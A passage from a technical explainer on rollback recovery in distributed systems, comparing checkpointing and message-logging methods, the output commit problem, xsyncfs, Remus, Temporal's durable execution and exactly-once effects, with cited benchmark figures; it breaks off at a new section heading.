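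Siachamis and colleagues compared all three approaches on one system, using the auction queries from their study of rollback. They tested coordinated checkpointing with aligned markers, uncoordinated checkpointing with a message log, and HMNR. Coordination did best when the load was spread evenly. On three of the four queries, its throughput matched that of a system without checkpoints until the number of workers reached 70, when it fell slightly on two of them. Uncoordinated checkpointing was about 10 percent slower than coordination. HMNR's throughput fell below half that of a system without checkpoints at larger scales, mainly because it made messages bigger. With 50 workers, it sent about 2.5 times as much data as a system without checkpoints, while the other two methods added at most 1 percent. The index rule attaches only one number to each message, so it avoids this overhead.

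Restarting was also faster with coordination, because the other methods had to fetch and prepare logged messages. With 100 workers, restarting with those methods could take up to ten times as long.

The ranking changed when some items were much more popular than others, which overloaded a few workers. The researchers raised the share of popular items from 10 to 20 and then 30 percent, using 10 workers at half the normal maximum load. With each step, the time to complete a coordinated checkpoint and the typical delay in processing a record both grew at least tenfold. Both figures stayed fairly low with the other two methods, because no operator had to wait for a marker from an overloaded one. The advantage in restart time largely disappeared too. On the query with a loop, the coordinated variant could not run, and uncoordinated checkpointing did about as well as HMNR.

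The comparison used plain versions of the methods in 60-second runs, so it is better evidence of everyday overhead than of rare, long rollbacks. For stream processing, it still gives a good reason to consider uncoordinated checkpoints where load is uneven, but no reason to choose HMNR.

### Choosing a method

Coordinated checkpointing is the safest default, because the designer knows in advance how far a crash can send the system back and how much storage it needs. It dominates high-performance computing, according to *StreamGuard* (2026), because the failure of one process there usually forces all the others to roll back anyway. Such programs also have natural pauses, for example at the end of an iteration, when no messages are on their way. Continuous data streams have no such pauses, and creating them is expensive. The main exceptions to the default depend on how the processes communicate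 and how evenly they share the work:

| System | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Processes work in rounds and wait for one another | Blocking joint checkpoint between rounds | One slow process delays all |
| Constant traffic, even load, no natural pause | Markers | In-transit messages need storing, or inputs need blocking |
| Many processes that communicate in small groups | Koo and Toueg's algorithm | A chain of messages can draw in every process |
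| One-way data flow with uneven load | Uncoordinated checkpoints with a message log | Slower restart |
| Few processes, light and irregular traffic, no separate control messages | Index rule | Unpredictable number of forced checkpoints |
| Small states and few messages | A save after every send | Cost rises with every message |

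## Logging messages so that a failed process can catch up

Rollback spreads because returning a process to a checkpoint undoes the messages it has sent since. Log-based recovery prevents this by rerunning the process from the checkpoint and giving it the same messages as before, in the same order. If the process behaves as it did the first time, it reaches its state from before the crash and sends the same messages again, so the processes that already received them don't have to roll back.

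In the A and B schedule, A crashes at minute 69 and restarts from A60. It received no messages after minute 60, so it only repeats nine minutes of work and resends the message it sent B at minute 65. B already has that message and discards the second copy. B loses nothing, so the total loss is nine process-minutes rather than 138. If B crashes at minute 69 instead, it restarts from B50 and resends A the message of minute 55, which A discards. B then needs the message that reached it at minute 67, which the system supplies from a log.

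Message numbers let receivers detect the duplicates. In Johnson and Zwaenepoel's scheme, described in *Distributed System Fault Tolerance Using Sender-Based Message Logging*, each process numbers the messages it sends, and each receiver keeps the highest number it has had from each sender. If messages from one sender always arrive in order, any message with that number or a lower one is a duplicate. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, replay is usually faster than the original run because the process doesn't have to wait for messages to arrive.

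### What has to repeat exactly

Replay assumes piecewise determinism, which means that a process's execution consists of intervals that each begin with a nondeterministic event. An event is nondeterministic if the process's earlier state does not determine its result. The usual example is the arrival of a message. Within an interval, the same starting state always leads to the same computations and outgoing messages. Replay will therefore reproduce any message the process sends, so sending a message is not a nondeterministic event.

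Real programs contain other nondeterministic events, and the recovery system has to find and record every one that matters. Operating system calls, for example, need different treatment depending on what they do. A call that returns the identity of the process's owner always gives the same answer, so it needs no record. A call that asks for the time of day needs one because replay must return the old time. A call that allocates memory or creates a process also needs a record, but replay must execute the call again, and Elnozahy and colleagues warn that reproducing the same result can be very complex.

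During replay, interrupts must take effect at exactly the same point in the program as in the original run. One method counts the instructions executed between interrupts, and it slowed the programs tested by less than 6 percent. Threads that share memory are harder to replay because the system has to repeat the order in which they used it. A recovery system that records only messages cannot reliably replay a program that also depends on interrupts or thread timing.

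The record needed to replay one nondeterministic event is called its determinant. *Message Logging* (Alvisi and Marzullo, 1998) defines the determinant of a message's arrival as four items: the sender, the number the sender gave the message, the receiver, and the message's position in the order the receiver took its messages. In the schedule, the message A sends at minute 65 is A's fourth and the fourth that B receives, so its determinant is ⟨A, 4, B, 4⟩.

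The determinant does not have to include the message's contents. In principle, replaying the sender will produce them again, so a stored copy only makes recovery faster. Replaying the senders does not reproduce the order in which messages arrived, however, because that order depends on network delays and scheduling.

### The no-orphans condition

Suppose that A's message of minute 65 asks B to reserve the last seat on a flight. B receives it at minute 67 and sends a confirmation at minute 68, which reaches A at minute 70. At minute 69, B receives a request for the same seat from a third process, C. B crashes at minute 71, before answering C, and restarts from B50. If no record of the requests' order survives, B may now receive C's request first and give the seat to C. A still holds B's confirmation, but B's new state does not show that B sent it. A has become an orphan, a process whose state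 depends on an event that recovery cannot reproduce.

Alvisi and Marzullo state exactly what prevents this. For a nondeterministic event *e*, let:

- Depend(*e*) be the set of processes whose state depends on *e*, which includes the process where *e* happened and any process that *e* has influenced through a chain of messages
- Log(*e*) be the set of processes that hold the determinant of *e* in working memory
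- stable(*e*) be true once no failure that the system tolerates can destroy the determinant, for instance because it is in stable storage

If a set *S* of processes crashes, a determinant that is not stable disappears when Log(*e*) ⊆ *S*, because everyone who held it has crashed. No surviving process is then an orphan only if every process that depended on *e* has crashed as well:

Log(*e*) ⊆ *S* ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ *S*

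This has to hold for every possible set of crashes, including the one in which exactly the members of Log(*e*) crash. Setting *S* = Log(*e*) gives Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*). A stable determinant cannot disappear, so the full condition, at every moment and for every event *e*, is:

¬stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*)

In words, if an event's determinant is not yet stable, every process that depends on the event must hold a copy.

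When A receives the confirmation, A and B both depend on the order of the requests. If only B holds the determinant, the condition fails. In pessimistic logging, B waits until the determinant is stable before confirming. In causal logging, B sends A the determinant along with the confirmation. In optimistic logging, B confirms immediately, and recovery rolls A back if B crashes before the determinant is stable.

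### Pessimistic logging

In its strictest form, pessimistic logging makes a process store the determinant of every event before acting on it. No process can then depend on an event that is not stable:

¬stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) = ∅

A weaker but sufficient rule lets a process start work on a message while the message's determinant is still being written to storage, provided that the process sends nothing until the determinant is stable. Until then, at most one process depends on the event, so the condition becomes |Depend(*e*)| ≤ 1. The rule also lets a process store several determinants in one write.

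Only the failed process has to recover. It restarts from its latest checkpoint and replays its log, while the others keep working and never become orphans. The system can delete older checkpoints and any log entries that precede the latest checkpoint. A process can also release output without coordinating with the others.

The price is the waiting, and Johnson and Zwaenepoel reduce it by keeping the log in the sender's memory instead of on disk. In the seat example, their protocol works as follows:

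1. A keeps a copy of its request in memory and sends the request to B.
2. B receives it, gives it the receive number 4 and returns that number to A.
3. A adds the number to its copy and sends B an acknowledgement.
4. B, which may already have worked out its answer, can now send the confirmation.

When B crashes at minute 71, its checkpoint B50 shows that it had received three messages, so the system collects messages numbered 4 and up from the other processes' logs. B first repeats the message it sent at minute 55. A has saved a checkpoint since receiving the original, so it tells B that this message no longer needs logging. B then receives A's request as number 4, reserves the seat for A again and sends a second confirmation, which A discards. If C had not yet recorded a number for its request, B can receive that request at any later point, because its effects have not reached any other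 process.

Johnson and Zwaenepoel tested the protocol on a network of Sun workstations. It slowed communication operations by about 25 percent, but it slowed programs overall by less than 16 percent in the worst case and by about 2 percent or less in most cases.

The protocol guarantees recovery from only one failure at a time. If A and B both crash, A can regenerate its request by replaying from A60, but the receive number that B gave the request was in A's memory and is lost. The system then compares what the processes depend on with what it can replay. If it can't reach a consistent state, it can warn the user or abort the program. Protocols that write determinants to disk avoid this limit, but their writes are slower.

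### Optimistic logging

Crashes are rare, and most determinants reach storage soon after the event. Strom and Yemini's optimistic logging (1985) relies on this. B confirms the seat immediately and writes its determinants to stable storage in the background. If the write finishes before B crashes, B replays its log and no other process has to do anything. Otherwise, recovery must find the orphans and roll them back.

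Optimistic logging therefore lets the no-orphans condition fail for a while but restores it by the end of recovery. With the symbol ◇ for "eventually", the requirement after a crash of the processes in *S* is:

Log(*e*) ⊆ *S* ⇒ ◇(Depend(*e*) ⊆ *S*)

Recovery meets this requirement by adding each orphan to *S*, as though it had failed too, and rolling it back until it no longer depends on a lost event.

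To find the orphans, each process keeps a dependency vector, with one entry for every process in the system. A patent on the method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes how it works. A process attaches its vector to every message it sends. A receiver takes the larger of the two values for each of the other processes, and raises its own entry by one because the message begins a new interval. If each entry counts the messages that a process had received, the vectors in the seat example develop like this:

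| Minute | Event | Process | Its vector (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Sends A a message | B | (2, 3, 0) |
| 57 | Receives that message | A | (3, 3, 0) |
| 65 | Requests the seat | A | (3, 3, 0) |
| 67 | Receives A's request | B | (3, 4, 0) |
| 68 | Confirms the seat | B | (3, 4, 0) |
| 70 | Receives the confirmation | A | (4, 4, 0) |

Suppose B crashes at minute 71, before storing the determinant of its fourth message. B can recover only as far as its third interval, and announces this. A's vector has a 4 in B's position, so A depends on an interval that B has lost. A goes back to A60 and works forward again to the point just before the confirmation arrived. B then receives both requests again, and either process may get the seat.

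After B rolls back, the next message it receives will again be its fourth. Each interval therefore also has an incarnation number, which increases when a process rolls back, so that other processes can tell the new fourth interval from the lost one. A delayed message that depends on the lost interval is an orphan too, and its receiver has to reject it.

If A had saved a checkpoint at minute 71, the checkpoint would have contained the false confirmation, and A would have had to return to an older one. Processes may therefore need to keep several checkpoints. But according to the patent, no process rolls back past the last checkpoint before its most recent state whose causes are all in stable storage.

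Johnson and Zwaenepoel, in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, proved that the system always has a single most advanced state to which it can recover. This state never moves backwards, and the domino effect cannot occur if the system eventually logs every message. A crash can still lose work that depends on determinants not yet written to storage, so a designer can reduce the possible loss by writing determinants more often.

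### How one crash can cause hundreds of rollbacks

Some optimistic systems let each process recover as soon as it is notified of a failure or rollback, without first agreeing with the other processes on a common state. A failed process announces what it has lost. Each orphan rolls back and then announces its own rollback, in case other processes depend on the work it has undone.

Suppose P0 fails, P1 depends on the work P0 lost, and P2 depends on both. P1 rolls back and makes an announcement. If P1's announcement reaches P2 before P0's does, P2 rolls back just far enough to remove its dependence on P1's lost work. When P0's announcement arrives, P2 may have to roll back further, in which case it will have rolled back twice and made two announcements. A fourth process, P3, can therefore receive one announcement from P0, one from P1 and two from P2, and roll back four times.

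The worst-case number of rollbacks doubles with each further process. Elnozahy and colleagues give it as 2^(*i*−1) for process P*i*, so a single crash could make P10 roll back 512 times.

The simplest remedy is to have only the failed process make an announcement. If the dependency vectors include indirect dependencies, P2 can determine from P0's announcement alone how far it must roll back. Alternatively, P1 can attach P0's original announcement to its own, so that P2 receives both together and rolls back only once.

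### Causal logging

Causal logging avoids both the waiting and the orphans by sending determinants with the messages that depend on them. B confirms the seat immediately and attaches ⟨A, 4, B, 4⟩ to the confirmation. A stores the determinant before acting on the confirmation. When B crashes, A can send the determinant back, so B processes the requests in the same order as before and gives the seat to A again.

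If the determinant of C's request exists only in B's memory, the crash destroys it. This does no harm because B had sent nothing since the request arrived, so no other process depends on it.

Alvisi and Marzullo define causal logging by the no-orphans condition plus one further requirement, that the processes holding a determinant should eventually be exactly those that depend on the event:

¬stable(*e*) ⇒ (Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*) ∧ ◇(Depend(*e*) = Log(*e*)))

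If at most *f* processes can fail at the same time, a determinant needs only *f* + 1 copies, each at a different process, to be stable, even if none is on disk. With *f* = 1, the copies at A and B are enough, and A does not have to pass the determinant on. With *f* = 2, A attaches it to its next message to a third process. If more than *f* processes fail together, every copy may be lost and the surviving processes can become orphans.

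Some causal protocols tolerate any number of failures. *Manetho*, by Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel, describes a system in which each process keeps an "antecedence graph" of every interval that may have influenced its current state. Each interval is a node, with an edge from the previous interval of the same process. If a message began the interval, the node has another edge from the interval in which the sender sent it. A process attaches to each message only the parts of the graph that the receiver lacks. It also writes the graph to stable storage from time to time, and no longer has to attach the parts it has saved. Senders keep the message contents.

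Recovery is more complicated than under pessimistic logging. In Manetho, it has these steps:

1. The failed process restores its latest checkpoint and asks every other process for what its graph says about the failed process's history.
2. Each process saves its graph and replies. For the time being, it refuses any message that depends on a later interval of the failed process than the ones it already has on record.
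3. The failed process merges the replies. The latest of its own intervals in the merged graph is the point it has to reach.
4. It tells the others to lift the restriction, then replays its work up to that point, fetching messages from the senders' logs.

The temporary refusal stops a delayed message from introducing a dependency that the merged graph does not cover. The surviving processes never roll back, and the failed one needs only its latest checkpoint. Manetho also handles further crashes during recovery, but it supports only nondeterministic events that can be recorded in the graph with little overhead.

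### What the methods cost

Rao, Alvisi and Vin, in *Egida*, compared five logging protocols on BT, CG, LU and SP, the fluid-dynamics programs that also appeared in the study of communication-induced checkpointing. They used four workstations and saved a checkpoint every five minutes. The table shows the extra running time when nothing failed:

| Protocol | BT | CG | LU | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
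| Pessimistic, receiver stores messages and determinants on disk | 33% | 109% | 114% | 28% |
| Pessimistic, sender keeps messages, determinants go to disk | 9% | 25% | 48% | 10% |
| Pessimistic, sender keeps messages, determinants go to other processes' memory | 3% | 19% | 80% | 16% |
| Optimistic | 1% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| Causal, with background writes to disk | 2% | 15% | 16% | 2% |

LU sent the most messages per second and slowed down the most under any protocol that made it wait. It also showed the largest difference between optimistic and causal logging, because processing the determinants attached to each message takes time.

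The protocols ranked differently in recovery than in normal operation. After one crash in CG, they took between 146 and 170 seconds to restore the failed process to its earlier state. After three simultaneous crashes, the slowest of the pessimistic protocols in normal operation recovered fastest, in 147 seconds, and optimistic logging took 161. The other three took about 200 seconds. When messages exist only in the senders' memory, a recovering process must wait for a failed sender to regenerate them.

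These times cover the restoration of the failed process, so they may understate the disruption from optimistic logging, which can also make surviving processes lose work. The percentages come from late-1990s disks and networks and would be different today. The same researchers, Rao, Alvisi and Vin, describe the choice in *The Cost of Recovery in Message Logging Protocols* as a complex trade-off, in which optimistic logging performs well both before and after a crash but is complicated to build.

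Coordinated checkpointing also avoids the domino effect, and it needs no log. Elnozahy's *On the Use and Implementation of Message Logging* found that logging slowed compute-intensive programs more than coordinated checkpointing did, but let them send output to the outside world much sooner. The 2002 survey therefore argues that the main reason to log messages is to release output quickly, rather than to let processes take checkpoints independently. It recommends combining the two methods, because coordinated checkpoints keep the logs short and recovery simple.

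### What practice chose

Every commercial implementation of message logging that the survey found was pessimistic, rather than optimistic or causal. One of these systems did not sell well, and the survey suggests that special hardware and extensive changes to the operating system may have made it too expensive.

Huang and Wang (1995), in *Why Optimistic Message Logging Has Not Been Used In Telecommunications Systems*, give a practical reason for preferring pessimistic logging. Telecommunications companies used logging to recover quickly and to confine the effects of a failure to one part of the system. Optimistic logging gives up some of these benefits for speed in normal operation. The companies could often reduce the overhead of pessimistic logging by using what they knew about the application.

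Durable-execution engines, which record the progress of a long-running program so that it can continue after a crash, now apply a similar idea to business software. In Temporal, one such engine, developers write the main sequence of steps as a "workflow" in an ordinary programming language. They put work that touches anything outside the workflow, such as a database query or a request to another service, into separate functions called activities. A worker process runs the code, and Temporal keeps an event history of the steps and their results in a database.

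Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as an example. The workflow adds up the prices, calls an activity to find the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and calls another activity to send the bill. If the worker crashes partway through a step, Temporal schedules the step again after a timeout, which is 10 seconds by default. A worker then runs the workflow code from the beginning with the original input.

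When the code reaches the distance calculation, the worker finds a matching entry in the history and uses the recorded result instead of calling the activity again. Once it passes the end of the history, it issues new requests. The original input takes the place of a checkpoint, and the recorded results act as determinants. The method is close to pessimistic logging, since Temporal stores an activity's result before the workflow continues with it.

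The activities need not be predictable, but the workflow code must make the same requests in the same order every time it runs with the same input and history. It therefore cannot choose its next step by reading the local clock or drawing an ordinary random number. Temporal's example is a workflow that sleeps for four hours if a random number is 50 or more. On the first run the number is 84, so the history records a timer. During replay the number is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the next activity. This request does not match the history, so replay cannot continue. By default Temporal keeps retrying, so the workflow can still recover if someone corrects the code.

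Developers can avoid the problem by getting times and random numbers through Temporal's own functions, which store the results in the history. Calls to language models also belong in activities, because a model may produce different output the second time.

Changing the program can break replay even when the code contains nothing random. If a developer swaps a timer and an activity while an order is in progress, replaying that order will fail. The same can happen when new code adds or removes an activity, a timer or a signal to another workflow. Temporal recommends keeping old workflows on workers that run the old code. Developers can also mark a change in the code so that old and new workflows each follow the right path.

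But replay does not detect every difference. Temporal compares an activity's type and identifier with the history, but not its arguments or its result. If new code calculates a different price for the pizzas after the bill has gone out, replay will accept the old billing step without an error, and the workflow will continue with a total that differs from the one on the customer's bill.

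## Holding output until no failure can revoke it

When a restarted process does something different the second time, other processes can roll back to match, but the outside world cannot.

In the seat example, suppose B prints a ticket for A's customer just before the crash, then gives the seat to C after the restart. Even after A rolls back, the first customer still holds a ticket for that seat. B's restored state has no record of printing it, so nobody may notice the conflict until the customer reaches the airport.

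### The output commit rule

Before releasing an output, a system must be able to recover the state that produced it, whatever failure follows. Elnozahy and colleagues credit the term "output commit problem" to Strom and Yemini's 1985 work. To meet this requirement, Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, granted in 1987, allows a message to leave the system once every earlier message that influenced it is in stable storage.

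"Whatever failure" means any failure the system is meant to tolerate. A system designed to tolerate only one crash at a time may release an output that two simultaneous crashes would revoke.

The rule also follows from the no-orphans condition, ¬stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*), if the outside world is treated as a process. Once the outside world receives an output, it belongs to Depend(*e*) for every event *e* that influenced the output. It stores no determinants for the system, so it never belongs to Log(*e*). The condition therefore holds only if stable(*e*) is true for every such event.

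Output has to come from an interval of work that the system can replay after a failure, and the sending process cannot guarantee this by storing only its own determinants. B may have written to disk that A's request arrived fourth, while the request itself depended on an earlier event at A that no process has logged. If both crash, A may send a different request or none at all. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore call an interval "stable" if the determinant of the event that began it is in stable storage, but "recoverable", as output requires, only if the system can replay everything up to and including that interval.

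A system that recovers from checkpoints alone has no determinants, so it can safely release output only once the recovery line for every tolerated failure falls after the point where the process produced that output. A checkpoint saved just before that point is not enough, because the restarted process may produce different output.

The rule does not tell a restarted process whether the output had already left when the crash came, which is a separate problem.

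### What each method has to do before a release

Under uncoordinated checkpointing, there may never be a safe moment to release output. In the original A and B schedule, the recovery line for a crash of both processes stays at minute 0 for as long as the pattern continues. If A printed a receipt at minute 10, such a crash could still roll A back to before the printing, even ten hours later. The survey's comparison of methods lists output commit as "not possible" here. Its text makes the slightly weaker claim that frequent output would require all the processes to work out the recovery line together, which would defeat the purpose of saving checkpoints independently.

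Under coordinated checkpointing, a process with output to send either starts a joint checkpoint or waits for the next scheduled one, and releases the output once that checkpoint is permanent.

Communication-induced checkpointing gives the sender less control. Suppose that A and B follow the index rule and A produces an output at minute 59. A saves its state with index 6 one minute later, but B does not save its checkpoint 6 until minute 67. If B crashed at minute 66, it would return to B50 and undo the message it sent at minute 55. A would then have to return to minute 57, before it produced the output. The output therefore has to wait at least eight minutes. A must also find out that B has saved its checkpoint, and the protocol has no separate messages for this.

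Under strict pessimistic logging, a process can release output without any special procedure. Under the weaker rule, it must first log any determinants it has deferred.

Under optimistic logging, the sender needs information about what other processes have stored. In the patent, each process keeps a dependency vector and a log vector, which holds the information it has on how far every process has logged its messages. Each output carries the dependency vector of the state that produced it. The output boundary function holds the output until every entry in the log vector has reached the corresponding entry in that dependency vector.

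In the patent's example, one process receives its sixth message and then sends a message to a second process, which receives it as its third and produces a line to print. The line depends on six messages at the first process and three at the second, or (6, 3). The second process has logged all three of its messages, but the first has not logged its sixth, so the line cannot be printed yet.

Processes can report their logging progress from time to time, so the wait depends on how often they write their logs and how often they report. A process that needs to send output sooner can ask the others to write their logs at once. Elnozahy and colleagues note that including indirect dependencies in the vectors makes output faster, presumably because the sender can immediately identify which processes to ask, though they also make messages larger.

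A process that uses causal logging already holds every determinant it depends on that is not yet stable, so it can write them to stable storage itself and then release the output without contacting other processes. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel list this fast output commit among Manetho's advantages.

### The waits compared

The survey ranks the methods only in words, so this example uses invented but plausible times to show how large the differences can be. Three processes cooperate. A message between them takes 1 ms, a small write to stable storage takes 1 ms, and saving a checkpoint takes 500 ms. The processes save or write in parallel, and the one with output to send coordinates any joint action.

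| Method | Survey's ranking | Steps before release | Wait for one output | Wait for 20 in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated checkpoints | Not possible | None that is sure to work | No limit | No limit |
| Communication-induced checkpoints | Very slow | Wait until messages have made the others save | Depends on traffic | Depends on traffic |
| Coordinated checkpoints | Very slow | Request 1 ms, save 500 ms, report 1 ms, record the decision 1 ms | 503 ms | About 10 s |
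| Optimistic logging | Slow | Request 1 ms, write 1 ms, reply 1 ms | 3 ms | 60 ms |
| Causal logging | Fast | Write 1 ms | 1 ms | 20 ms |
| Pessimistic logging, strict form | Fastest | None | None | None |

The last column applies when the process cannot start on the next output until it has released the previous one. A person would not notice the difference between the three logging methods, but would notice a 10-second wait. The figure for optimistic logging assumes that the process has to ask the other processes. If they have already reported logging everything the output depends on, the process can release the output immediately.

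### Delay and slowdown are separate costs

Pessimistic logging comes first in the table because it has already done its logging by the time an output is ready. In its strict form, a process spends 1 ms logging every message it receives, whether or not any output follows. If it receives 50 messages between outputs, it spends one second on logging over 20 outputs. Causal logging spends 20 ms on writes over the same 20 outputs, plus the overhead of attaching determinants to messages. The table ranks methods by how long an output waits, so a designer who also cares about how much the program slows down may choose differently.

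Under the weaker pessimistic rule, the process can batch its logging by storing all 50 determinants in one write just before the output. The output then waits 1 ms instead of leaving at once, but the time spent on logging falls from a second to 20 ms. This works only if the process has nothing to send in the meantime, so a process that sends messages often saves much less.

With joint checkpoints, batching may be the only way to keep up with frequent output. At four outputs per second, a separate checkpoint for each would take about two seconds of saving for every second of work. If the system instead collects outputs for five seconds and releases them after one joint checkpoint, saving takes about a tenth of the time, even if all processes stop during the checkpoint. However, the average output then waits three seconds. An output that depends on another's result can't share a checkpoint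 with it.

### Holding output while data reach the disk

A single computer has a small version of the same problem. A program that saves a file usually continues while the data are still in memory. If it displays a message that the file is safe and the power fails before the data reach the disk, the data are lost, but the user has already seen the message. A synchronous file system prevents this by making the program wait at every write until the data are on disk, which is slow.

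*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale et al., 2006) makes the output wait instead of the program. This approach is called external synchrony because an observer outside the computer cannot tell it from a system in which the program waits. Only what reaches the screen, the network or another external device counts as output. Telling the program that a write is complete does not count, since nobody outside can see it.

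Their file system for Linux, xsyncfs, works in this way:

1. When a program writes to a file, xsyncfs returns control immediately and marks the program as dependent on data that are not yet on disk.
2. Any process that receives something from a marked program, for instance through a file or shared memory, inherits the mark.
3. If a marked process sends output, the operating system holds it in a buffer and lets the process continue.
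4. The held output prompts xsyncfs to write the data to disk at once. When the data are safe, the operating system releases the output.

If no output is waiting in the buffer, xsyncfs writes to disk only every five seconds, so it can combine many changes in one write. It writes sooner when output is waiting. A file benchmark that produced no output ran 14 percent faster under this policy than under one that started writing after every change, and a database with one client ran 35 percent faster. A web server, which sends output constantly, ran no faster.

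To test the guarantee, the researchers cut the power to a computer while it was writing to its disk and reporting each completed write to a second computer. They then looked for reported writes that were missing from the disk. Xsyncfs lost none, but ext3, the standard Linux file system, lost some even in synchronous mode unless it also forced the drive to flush its cache.

On the file benchmark, xsyncfs took at most 7 percent longer than ext3 in its fast, unsafe mode. Ext3 in its fully safe mode took more than a hundred times as long as xsyncfs. For a web server with 50 connections, throughput fell by at most 8 percent, and the average request took at most 33 ms longer. The hundredfold gap reflects the spinning disks of the time and would be narrower on faster storage. The small slowdown relative to the unsafe mode depends less on the storage, since it comes mainly from tracking which process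 depends on which data.

Nightingale and colleagues present the idea as an application of the output commit problem, but the guarantee covers less than rollback recovery does. Xsyncfs preserves only files, so after a power failure a program has to restart from whatever it had saved. It also tracks dependencies only within one computer, so it treats every message to another machine as output, even if that machine could roll back too. When a program makes a system call whose effects xsyncfs cannot track, xsyncfs blocks the program until its data are on disk.

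### Holding output while a whole machine is copied

*Remus* (Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues) applied the same principle to everything a computer is running. The protected software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state another program can copy. A second physical machine holds the latest copy and takes over if the first one fails. The backup's memory serves as stable storage because Remus aims to survive the failure of one machine at a time.

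Remus repeats a cycle of four stages, up to 40 times a second:

1. It pauses the virtual machine briefly, copies whatever has changed since the last cycle into a buffer, and lets the machine run on.
2. It sends the changes to the backup.
3. The backup acknowledges them once it has the complete set.
4. Remus releases the network output that the virtual machine produced before the pause.

The outside world thus sees the machine as it was some tens of milliseconds ago. If the first machine fails, the backup resumes from its last complete copy, and any work done since then is lost along with its output. The new run may differ from the lost work, which no one outside has seen. Remus therefore does not need to assume piecewise determinism. The researchers chose not to replay events because they considered replay impractical on machines whose processors share memory.

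Remus does not need to log incoming messages either. A virtual machine's acknowledgement of a message is output, so Remus holds it with the rest. If a crash wipes out the work that followed the message, Remus never sends the acknowledgement, and a sender that uses a reliable network protocol resends the message. Disk writes are invisible from outside, so the first machine performs them immediately. The backup keeps its copies of the writes in memory until it has the checkpoint they belong to.

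The researchers cut the network connection at each of the four stages while the virtual machine was compiling the Linux kernel and drawing graphics on another computer. They ran each test twice. The backup took over in about a second every time, the connection to the other computer survived, and a check of the disk found no inconsistencies.

Remus costs far more than external synchrony, because it copies changed memory as well as files. Two benchmarks separate the costs. Compiling the kernel sends little to the outside world, so it shows how much the copying slows a program. The web server shows how long output waits, because its memory changed so fast that Remus often could not keep to the chosen schedule:

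| Checkpoints per second, as configured | Extra time to compile the kernel | Average checkpoint interval for the web server |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 100 ms |
| 20 | 52% | 61 ms |
| 30 | 80% | 49 ms |
| 40 | 103% | 43 ms |

More frequent checkpoints shorten the wait but slow the program. At the highest checkpoint frequency, the compilation took twice as long as without protection, and the web server's checkpoints averaged 43 ms apart instead of the intended 25 ms. At every setting, the server reached little more than a quarter of its normal score. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the delay in releasing output, and suggest that Remus suits programs that can tolerate a slow network. They also tried compressing the changes before sending them, which typically reduced the data to a tenth of its size and should shorten the wait.

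The guarantee depends on each machine correctly detecting when the other has failed. If every link between them breaks while both are still running, each treats the other as crashed. The first machine continues without protection, and the backup starts running from its last copy. Remus cannot stop either one, so both may send output, and their outputs may contradict each other.

### When the next step needs an answer

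A buffer hides the commit delay only while the program has other work to do. If the next step needs a reply from outside, the program must wait for the full commit, as it would without a buffer, because the request can't be sent until the state that produced it is recoverable. The 20 outputs in sequence are an example. With Remus, 20 such exchanges at an average delay of 43 ms would add about 0.86 seconds. The same limit applies to holding back an email or a payment once a later step needs to know the result.

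A device that sends the system a message may expect an acknowledgement within a fixed time, and will treat a longer delay as a failure. The patent proposes splitting the acknowledgement in two. The first confirms that the message has arrived and allows the device to send the next. The second, sent when the message is in stable storage, allows the device to discard its copy. This works only with devices that can be programmed to distinguish the two.

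If the receiver can undo its own work, the system need not hold the output. The patent gives the example of a database that can carry out a transaction provisionally. Because the database can still roll back, it is not part of the outside world for that transaction. The output boundary function sends the request immediately, and the database starts work. The boundary function then commits the transaction once the request's causes are all in stable storage, or aborts it if a crash has turned the request into an orphan. An abort wastes some work, but in the usual case, without a crash, the answer comes sooner.

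## When a crash falls between an effect and its record

Even if a process obeys the output commit rule, it cannot tell after a restart whether it sent an output before the crash. Suppose a process decides to pay a $100 invoice and logs everything that led to the decision, so the rule allows it to send the payment request. If it crashes around the time it sends the request, replay returns it to the point where it would pay, and it must either send the request, possibly for the second time, or skip it.

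Resending a message within the system does no harm, because receivers track message numbers and discard duplicates. A bank or a mail server outside the system discards duplicates only if its operator designed it to.

### Acting first or recording first

Paying means sending a request to the bank, and recording the payment means writing to the process's own stable storage. These are separate steps, so a crash can fall between them in either order:

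- If the process pays first, it may crash before writing the record. After the restart it finds no sign of the payment and pays again.
- If the process writes the record first, it may crash before paying. After the restart it finds the payment marked as made and never pays.

If a system makes a payment before recording it, and repeats the payment until a record exists, the payment will happen, but perhaps more than once. This is at-least-once execution. If the system records the payment first, the payment may never happen, which is at-most-once execution. Exactly-once execution needs both guarantees.

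Durable-execution engines face the same choice. In Temporal's pizza workflow, a worker may send the bill and crash before Temporal stores the result. If Temporal then retries the activity, the customer gets a second bill.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 agent workflows that each made a lasting change in the outside world, and tested each workflow in both orders. They caused a failure between the two steps, then used the agent framework's own recovery to resume from the latest checkpoint. They counted a run as failed if recovery repeated an effect that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

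| External effect | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 (94%) | 93 (97%) |

Every failure in this experiment fell in the gap between an effect and its record, so the percentages measure how often such a failure does harm. They don't measure how often one occurs, which depends on how long the gap lasts. The gap lasts milliseconds if a step saves immediately after paying, but a minute if the step does another minute of work before saving.

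The order of the steps only determines whether a crash between them risks repeating the effect or losing it. A duplicate reminder is a small nuisance, so it makes sense to send the reminder before recording it. For a large transfer, recording first may be better, because a missed payment may be easier to fix than a double one.

More logging does not close the gap either. Barga, Lomet and Weikum (2002), in *Recovery Guarantees for General Multi-Tier Applications*, proved that their recovery scheme could hide every failure from users except those during the last exchange with the outside world. If a computer crashes before confirming that a message reached the screen, it has to display the message again, and the user may see it twice. They argued that any conceivable recovery method has this limit unless the device can help. A cash machine with a mechanical counter can, because the restarted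 program can read the counter to check whether the money came out.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

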